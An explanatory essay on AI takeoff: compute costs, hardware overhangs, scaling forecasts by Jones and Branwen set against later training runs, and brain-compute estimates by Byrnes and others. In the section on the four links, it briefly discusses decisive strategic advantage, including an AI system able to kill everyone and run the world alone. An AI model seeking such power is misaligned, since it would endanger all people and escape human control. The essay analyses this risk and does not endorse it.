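# Could a small hardware investment turn narrow AI into general intelligence and give one actor decisive power?

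## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some researchers and writers expect artificial intelligence to go quickly from being good at particular tasks to being good at nearly everything, once somebody uses far more computing hardware to run a method that already works. For example, a laboratory might have a program that plays one board game better than any person. The laboratory, or a richer rival, then spends a hundred times as much on chips, trains a bigger version, and finds that it can also write software, plan a factory and design a drug. In another version of the idea, the budget matters less because a researcher discovers a much better method, and the chips it needs are already cheap and plentiful.

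Many of these writers add that whoever reaches general intelligence first could gain power that no rival could resist. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Three laboratories might make the same leap within a month of one another, so that none of them dominates. Or one country might come to dominate through twenty years of steady improvement, without a sudden leap.

A contributor to a 2021 forum thread, *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near*, wrote the scenario as a history told from 2031. In the story, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, already has nearly everything a superintelligence needs but is too small. Bigger networks reach the scale of a human brain in 2022 and general intelligence in 2023. Another contributor objected that this was much too quick, since somebody has to build the supercomputers, write the code that spreads the work over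 them and persuade a budget committee to pay. General intelligence did not arrive in 2023, but the missed date is little evidence of whether size was all that AlphaGo lacked.

What counts as a "small" investment depends on the investor, because a sum that is enormous for a research group can be minor for a large company or a state. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* grew out of OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In the same thread, he wrote that a leap well beyond GPT-3 would take a vastly larger budget, but he estimated that budget at a tenth of the cost of one failed drug candidate.

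A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a closely related family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do, but people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Byrnes uses a demanding standard in the essay *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't count today's language models as AGI because none of them could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Under a less demanding standard, AGI arrives sooner and requires a smaller improvement over existing systems, so a forecast of "sudden AGI" means little unless the forecaster specifies the standard.

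### Compute and what it costs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

A developer uses training compute once, to produce a model. The computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Run-time compute is the calculation the finished model needs each time it works on a problem. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, adds an earlier use of compute, which is searching through possible programs for a design worth training. The group supposes that this search takes much more compute than training, and that training takes much more than running the model.

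Analysts commonly measure mixed stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with the same computing power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, and its rental price at $1.17 to $1.78 an hour, depending on the kind of provider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that an H100 cost about $30,000 to buy in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

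One H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, or about 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs some 281,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in just under twelve days. Renting them for that time would cost roughly $330,000 to $500,000, and buying them would cost $26 million. A run a hundred times larger would cost $33 million to $50 million in rent, but finishing it in the same twelve days would require obtaining 100,000 chips, worth $2.6 billion, and making them work together. Real runs cost more because programs run below the chips' peak speed and because these figures leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

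The price of running a method also falls as chips improve, even if nobody improves the method. Epoch AI finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The gains were uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as a new generation of chips took over. At the average rate, a method left unused for five years would cost about a seventh as much to run.

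Better methods also save money. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a tenth as much, the same chips can do ten times the useful work. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. A laboratory can use it to estimate how much a larger training run will reduce error before paying for it, but nobody has a formula that predicts from a model's error whether it can run a company.

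### Two meanings of hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when available hardware could support much more capable AI than anyone is yet using it for. People apply the term to two different situations.

One meaning is that the chips and money to build a far stronger system are available today, but nobody has built it because nobody has realised that it would work. When somebody tries, the result surprises people because no intermediate systems came first to prepare them for it. People used the term this way in the 2020 argument over GPT-3.

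AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. A great many such systems would then probably follow soon after the first. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare.

The amount of hardware a finished system needs to run affects how widely it can be used, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the system needs one H100 to work at the pace of one person, the thousand chips that trained it can run a thousand copies the day after training ends, for less than two dollars an hour each. If it needs ten thousand H100s, an hour of its work costs at least $11,700, and most employers will keep hiring people.

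The two situations need not occur together. A laboratory that already spends all it can on training can't build anything bigger, but it may be able to run a huge number of copies of whatever it finishes. Copies alone may not amount to a jump. AI Impacts compares AI with an audio player. Good new software can spread to every machine very fast, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On that reasoning, easy copying makes a jump larger when something else has caused it, but does not start one.

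Branwen gives a longer list of separate overhangs in the 2021 thread: the slack in an ordinary corporate research budget, the steady fall in hardware prices, the savings from compressing a large model into a small one, and all the world's computers from the perspective of an AI system acting on its own. He wrote that GPT-3 had used up only the slack in research budgets. The claim that "we are in an overhang" therefore needs to specify which hardware it means and what that hardware would be used for.

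### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts calls an advance well above the earlier trend a discontinuity, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Five years ago the best result was 600 units, and results had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then raises the best result to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large.

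AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in computer chess ratings in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. This would still fall short of the ten-year threshold.

Some of the measure's rules affect how it applies to AI. The group excludes the step from zero to one because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Otherwise, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years ahead. So a system would not qualify as a jump just because it was the first AGI. Catching up does not count either. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in a day, it scores zero. Researchers also have to judge whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential before they can calculate a score.

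The number of years of progress a leap represents also depends on how fast the quantity was growing before. If it had been growing by 10% a year, a hundredfold leap equals about 48 years of progress. If it had been quadrupling every year, the same leap equals a little over three years, too few to count under the ten-year rule. Because AI moves so fast, a leap in AI could alarm everyone and still equal only a few years of progress.

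Progress can be extremely fast without any jump. If a system's abilities double in a year, then in six months, then in three, each step still follows from the earlier trend. An intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, could look like this. AI Impacts says that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people might find it hard to tell from one. The practical difference is that continuous progress produces weaker systems first, which people can learn from, even if they don't have much time to do it.

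### Four links that can fail separately

For a purchase of chips to give one actor power over the world, four things must be true. First, a suitable method must already exist or be close. Second, more hardware must make that method general, not just better at a narrow task such as playing Go. Third, one actor must get there before the others respond, which is hard if they have similar chips and can see that something has worked. Fourth, the lead must give that actor decisive power.

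That last condition is usually called decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for one actor, such as a company or a government, to dominate the world if it chose to. Byrnes uses the phrase for an AI system that has the opportunity to kill everyone and run the world alone. That is a different danger from a firm with an obedient AI system.

Any of the four links can fail even if the others hold, and moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each link a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 6%. At 80% per link, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. These percentages are illustrative, not anyone's estimates, but they show how two people who differ only a little on each link can end up far apart on the conclusion.

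The links are not wholly independent. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, because otherwise rivals are never far behind. But if progress is fast enough, a six-month lead may put the leader far ahead in absolute terms even without a discontinuity.

### Where the ideas come from

The dispute over whether AI lacks hardware or ideas is about fifty years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that computers were a million times too weak to match intelligent nervous systems, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient but AI still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

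Moravec later estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. In a draft chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that matching the retina would take about 1 billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s, and observed that AI tends to improve at the pace at which its researchers get faster computers. If we loosely treat one instruction as one FLOP, a single H100 now exceeds his figure about tenfold. Either the figure was too low or human-level AI needs more than speed. His estimate also covers only the compute needed to run a mind and leaves out the compute needed to train it.

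In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson and Moravec discussed whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the typical machine, buying supercomputers for a few researchers and firing the rest could greatly speed up the field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published the same year, Bostrom (1998) used the prospect of brain-scale hardware to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

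In late 2008, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the blog Overcoming Bias, and they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would take off. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the likelihood of a very abrupt takeoff and the prospect of AI that improves itself among the topics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to a wide readership.

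This history has produced three views. The first is that a known method needs only a bigger budget. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues from GPT-3 that neural networks become more general as they are trained on more data with more compute. The second is that a new method would run on cheap hardware. Byrnes believes that there is a far more powerful and fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. The third is that spending and progress rise together, because developers take cheap improvements as soon as they appear and leave few large ones unused. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but still considers the question open.

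## View one: a known method needs only a bigger budget

*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) argued that large technology companies could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3 but had not realised it. Jones was writing two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and he expected it to set off projects a hundred times larger at firms such as Google and Facebook within months. His argument rests mostly on cost calculations.

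Jones estimated that the compute to train GPT-3 cost $5 million, and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital equipment, so a $1 billion training run would have cost 2.5% of what one of them spent on the two each year. That is 200 times $5 million, enough for a hundredfold increase in compute without cheaper chips. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from market.

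With cheaper hardware, the same budget could buy more compute. Jones measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which comes to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The $5 million estimate assumed V100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of the time, at $10,000 each and 30 trillion operations a second. Thirty-three of them make a petaFLOP/s, and spreading their price over a year gives about $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000. For a lower bound, he used a $1,000 gaming card that could reach 125 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate. Eight of them would do the same work for about $22 a day, which he rounded to $25.

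At $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day, $1 billion buys about 275 times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the floor price of $25, it buys about 11,000 times as much. Buying a thousand times as much for $1 billion requires a price of about $275, well above the floor. Jones doubted that anyone could reach the floor in practice, because GPT-3 would then have appeared much sooner.

Jones was less sure what a thousandfold increase would produce, but thought it plausible that the model would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. Investors would then pay for still larger models, and in principle a state could spend $1 trillion, which he compared to the Apollo programme's share of GDP. If the model was not obviously competitive with people, he hoped that progress would slow to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two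 years.

### From predicting text to general intelligence

Jones calculates what a firm could buy, and Branwen explains why the purchase might be worth making. According to what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that keeps working as it grows, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

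The argument depends on what a model must learn in order to predict text. Branwen measures its error in bits per character, using numbers he calls illustrative. A model that has learned nothing has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Between 1 and 2 bits, the model produces text that sounds human for a few lines. People doing the same task have an error of about 0.7 bits.

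Most of the interesting errors lie in that last gap. A model might predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or describe a character as alive and then as dead ten sentences later. Such mistakes are rare, so correcting them hardly changes the average error. Even choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character. But a model that avoided all such mistakes would have to keep track of causes, motives and logic, and Branwen asks on what grounds anyone could then deny that it understood.

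For years the argument seemed to him like a magic trick. He worried that a model might need more text than exists, or might use up its capacity on surface facts and never get to reasoning. GPT-3 changed his mind because its error kept falling along the forecast curve and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay from the same period, disputes the step from lower error to intelligence. On that account, larger models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. A scaling law can't settle this because it only predicts the error.

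Branwen also estimated how much compute it would take to predict text as well as a person does. He assumed that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a human and extended the curve, which gave 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Branwen, who called the extrapolation irresponsible, put the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020, so even an enthusiast's estimate placed human-level prediction far beyond Jones's $1 billion run. However, he thought a hundredfold increase in compute might give human-like performance in many domains, well before prediction became perfect.

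### Money without conviction

Branwen argued that Google had not already spent such a small budget because its researchers did not believe in scaling. In his view, Google Brain, the company's in-house research group, was too practical to spend money on something so speculative. DeepMind, which Google also owned, expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's components one at a time. Each component would need plenty of compute, but somebody would have to invent it first. OpenAI had less funding and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it made a start-up's bet that simple methods would keep improving with size.

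He wrote that rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared, he knew of no comparable model with more than 17 billion.

Jones and Branwen therefore disagreed about what would happen next. Jones expected several companies to rush in at once, which would produce a jump but leave nobody clearly dominant. Branwen thought an arms race unlikely and expected rivals to hold back until it was too late to overtake OpenAI. In his version one actor leads, but only while the others remain unconvinced. That may not be long. His essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that using it gave the secret away.

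### How long the increase took

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold project. Jones agreed, called his own post "shrill" and wrote that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely. He wrote that one of his mistakes was treating his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and knew of nobody else who had. He still believed that firms could afford vastly larger projects, but he now thought it much harder to persuade the people who controlled the money.

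The table compares later training runs with GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its own research, and the others come from Epoch AI's list of large models.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | 40 |
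| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 200 | 55 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | 55 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | 59 |

Epoch AI classes its figures for GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-4.5 as low-precision, and any of them could be off by a factor of two or more. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026. Developers now publish little about their training, so there may be larger runs that outsiders have not been able to estimate.

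On these figures, the hundredfold increase took more than three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a thousandfold increase a little over four, so Jones was describing the usual growth happening in months instead of years.

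Jones was much closer on affordability. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is about $85 per petaFLOP/s-day, which falls between his two prices. The training run exceeded his thousandfold increase in compute for half his budget. Much of the saving came from chips that did not exist in 2020.

Scaling also improved models, at least as measured by test scores. Compute and scores are related closely enough that Epoch AI can estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its results on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch knows, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method works only among models that use compute about equally efficiently, so scores also depend on efficiency.

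Neither of Jones's outcomes followed Grok 4. The model did not take over a wide range of economic activities, and the build-up of hardware did not slow to the pace of Moore's law. In 2026 Epoch AI found that sales of AI computing power were still growing much faster than Moore's law. Investors were evidently willing to pay for the next model before one had surpassed people.

### Why it took years

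Branwen's explanation fits the first two years well. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, he reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. He still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note, he calls this his most important wrong prediction and describes ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as the "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into action. By his account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page, and nobody at OpenAI expected the reaction.

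Training compute did not jump after ChatGPT convinced developers to spend, as it should have if a lack of conviction had been the only obstacle. It grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or about fourfold if the period ends with Grok 4. These estimates are few and uncertain, so they can't rule out a modest acceleration. But they make it unlikely that developers were ready to buy a hundredfold increase as soon as they were convinced, which means something else was limiting growth by then.

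Firms may have held back partly because the same run will cost less later. One reply to Jones's post overlooked the option of waiting when it argued that a firm would be mad not to risk $1 billion on a trillion-dollar technology, even with a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year, and that hardware efficiency had been improving by about 35% a year. On those figures, a firm that postpones a $1 billion run by a year can get the same result for about $250 million. Sevilla also cited DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, on the risk that a long run goes horribly wrong, which is a reason to learn from each size of run before trying a larger one. A firm that fully believed in scaling could therefore still scale up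 in steps, though it would have to weigh the savings against the risk that a rival got there first.

Chip supply seems to have mattered most among the physical limits that Jones considered. He worked out that GPT-3 had used about $5 million worth of V100s, or 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter. A single project a hundred times larger would therefore have needed a whole quarter's sales, and he warned that several at once could saturate the supply. In 2022 Branwen described a shortage in which many researchers never got the V100's successor and five-year-old V100s remained in heavy use. The H100 then sold out too. According to Sevilla, manufacturers were short of the machines that package a processor together with its memory.

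Networking was a real difficulty, but faster chips reduced it. Jones had worried about connecting 500,000 V100s, when GPT-3 had needed about 500. At the V100 speed he assumed, about 15,000 H100s have the same peak speed as 500,000 V100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Engineers did therefore learn to build clusters more powerful than the one Jones doubted, though it took them several years and two new generations of chips.

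The scaling law's predicted limit did not stop developers from using far more compute. OpenAI's analysis suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's total, and Grok 4 used nearly 600 times the predicted limit. Developers did change their training methods along the way. DeepMind's Chinchilla project produced new scaling laws in 2022, which implied that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size. Branwen concluded that developers would stop adding parameters and train models of the existing size for longer.

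More training required more text. Jones had estimated that training with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would take 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and he thought the world's books alone could supply them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta therefore needed and found more text than Jones had estimated, even though it used only about 120 times GPT-3's compute.

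Jones did not expect running costs to stop anyone. GPT-3 produced about 500 pages per dollar, and he assumed that a model with a thousand times the training compute would cost a thousand times as much to run, or $2 a page. His own rule for data implies about 6 cents a page, because if the text grows with the square root of compute, so does the model, which makes it only about 32 times larger. But total demand became a constraint even though each page was cheap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to run finished models, and those chips are unavailable for training.

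His last worry was that competition would drive profits towards zero, because nothing like a drug patent protects a trained model. Competitors did arrive, but the prospect of thin profits did not stop them from spending. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Branwen still holds the scaling view. In a 2020 essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards systems a hundred times larger, trained on video, images and text, and able to act on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes."

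A surprise purchase is much harder now than it was when GPT-3 cost $5 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Obtaining all the rest would have increased its total only seven- to tenfold. Transformer reports that a company would have to expand its capacity tenfold each year to release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a pace the analyst it interviewed called unrealistic.

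Even the present growth in training compute may be hard to sustain. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. It expects that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

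Some developers have instead spent heavily on reinforcement learning, a newer stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This resembles Jones's argument on a smaller scale, because a method that had received little compute could quickly absorb far more. New methods can also reduce the budget needed, so a laboratory that had only enlarged GPT-3's method would have overpaid. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods researchers developed around September 2024 let a developer match GPT-4.5 with about $20 million of initial training instead of $200 million. This probably allowed OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

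Others have applied the idea of an overhang beyond hardware. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post from December 2025, applies Jones's question to programmers. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who felt that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the AI tools already available. Boris Cherny, creator of the programming tool Claude Code, reported that the tool had written all 259 code changes he submitted in thirty days. The post notes that Cherny has an incentive to promote his product and that many of the changes may have been small.

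Readers were divided. One agreed that people were using the tools badly, and said that just asking Claude Code to review its own work improved the result. Another had asked it to write code to restore a user's session after a lost connection. It failed to design a working solution, and after the programmer supplied one, it left the crucial step out of the code. If the tenfold gain is real, it would be better evidence for a sudden jump than for one actor's dominance, since a programmer at any firm with the same tools could learn to achieve it.

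## View two: a new method would run on cheap hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, think that general intelligence depends on a method nobody has found yet, and that a small group will be able to afford the hardware for it. Billion-dollar training runs are hard to hide and few firms can pay for them, but Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect neither fact to protect anyone.

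Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. "Foom" is slang for AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly. He believes that language models will never be able to found and run a large company unaided, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He thinks developers are making up for the wrong method with huge amounts of compute and laborious engineering. Once somebody has the right method and it starts to look relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better than people in essentially every field, within two years. He thinks a single training run might be enough to get there. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away.

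### What the brain shows

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers of neurons each. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning over a lifetime. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. A correct and complete theory would let a programmer build a simulation that does what people do, and existing simulations fall far short of that. So there is at least one powerful learning method that nobody understands, and humans are evidence that it can produce general intelligence.

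Byrnes argues from the genome that the method is fairly simple. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. They can't hold an adult's knowledge, so they must hold a compact recipe for acquiring it. But a short recipe can still take a very long time to find. Byrnes makes this point himself with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof may turn out to be elegant, but nobody has found it despite a $1 million prize.

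People have also used the same brain design to farm, do science, and build computers and rockets, though our ancestors did none of these things on the savannah. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets noticeably better within hours without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that one AI design could likewise teach itself any job. He expects that developers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would instead collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

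Finally, little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which suggests that the last step to general intelligence did not need much new machinery. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and AI hardware, describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat larger and trained for longer. He credits the leap to language, which allowed people to pass on what they had learned. If he is right, humans pulled ahead through size and shared knowledge, and language models already draw on both. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a small biological change can have enormous effects, but not whether the important change was to the algorithm.

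### Yudkowsky's argument from inefficiency

Yudkowsky's argument starts from his view that the brain computes very inefficiently. In a passage that Cannell quotes, he notes that neurons must pump thousands of ions back and forth before they can fire again, and puts the brain's energy efficiency at about half a million times below the physical limit. He also thinks its software is less than 1% efficient. He adds that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, compared with about a hundred for a brain. Some calculations that require enormous resources from slow neurons working in parallel should therefore take little computing power on a chip.

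Yudkowsky therefore thinks AGI could run on much smaller machines than Byrnes has in mind. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers got AGI onto a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that he knew of no written justification for these claims, and he doubted that the 286's maximum of 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge of the world. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the eventual limit, the first AGI could still need a data centre, because its builders won't have had a thousand years to improve it.

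In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell had already disputed the premise that the brain is inefficient. In his follow-up, he replies that the physical limit applies to exotic reversible computers, which would use little energy but would be huge, slow or fragile. He compares the brain to a car, which nobody calls inefficient just for travelling far below the speed of light. As for speed, a chip with nearly 100 billion transistors wastes almost all of them if it performs one instruction at a time. The AI systems that work best are highly parallel, as the brain is.

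I would be a mistake to treat energy as decisive, however.

Byrnes calculates that a chip using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, which is less than his local minimum wage. His case for cheap hardware depends on how many operations a mind needs.

### How much calculation a mind needs

Byrnes starts from a report on the brain's computing power by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Neurons pass signals, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's range is 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike at a synapse, which gives a full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

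Byrnes trims it at each step:

- He prefers 10^14 synapses, because he traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons like the cortex's best-connected ones.
- He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is the better average, but keeps 1 as the upper end.
- He allows 1 FLOP per spike, because one plausible model of what synapses do in the cortex needs only simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

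That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's estimate. Byrnes considers it a very conservative upper bound, since engineers who understood the algorithm would not need to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that this alone could cut the requirement a hundredfold, but admits that he gives no justification for the figure.

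An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to the bound. In 2023 Byrnes gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with this card could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave 85% odds that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could do it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both forecasts are about running a finished system three years after the method becomes widely known, so they are compatible with a first version that needs far more computing power.

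Training takes longer. A brain working at 10^14 FLOP/s performs roughly 10^23 FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). A thousand RTX 4090s at full use would perform as many operations in about two weeks.

Other estimates of the brain's computation give very different costs. The table assumes 30 years of learning, except in Cannell's row, which uses his direct estimate of the training total. The costs are for rented H100s that always run at peak speed.

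| Estimate | Rate (FLOP/s) | Training total (FLOP) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 | $33,000 to $50,000 |
| Cannell | not used | 10^24 to 10^26 | $330,000 to $50 million |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 10^26 | $33 million to $50 million |

A researcher known as Davidad also estimates about 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, because learning seems to involve complicated chemistry inside the cell that simple models of spikes leave out. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was higher still, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects the forecasters were picturing a scaled-up language model.

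GPT-3's training already used three times the total in the first row, and Grok 4's used five times the total in the last row. So on any of these estimates, the largest developers have enough hardware to match a lifetime of human brain activity. Whether anyone else does depends on the estimate. At $50,000, a university group could try the experiment repeatedly, but at $50 million it would need a wealthy backer for a single attempt.

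One reader of the 2025 essay estimated that the computation in a human lifetime is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would cost roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 in five years. Both costs are plausible. At the same hourly rental prices, the computation would cost $100,000 to $150,000 if the chips ran at peak speed, and real programs run slower. The expected fall matches the recent trend in chip prices. The reader thought cheap compute made a new method more likely in the next decade, but that such reasons alone should not raise anyone's probability above about 25%.

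Byrnes expects the new method to need less compute than his upper bound, reaching human level with a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He imagines researchers using "ten H100s or whatever", which at peak speed would do that much computation in a little over three weeks and cost $7,000 to $10,000 to rent.

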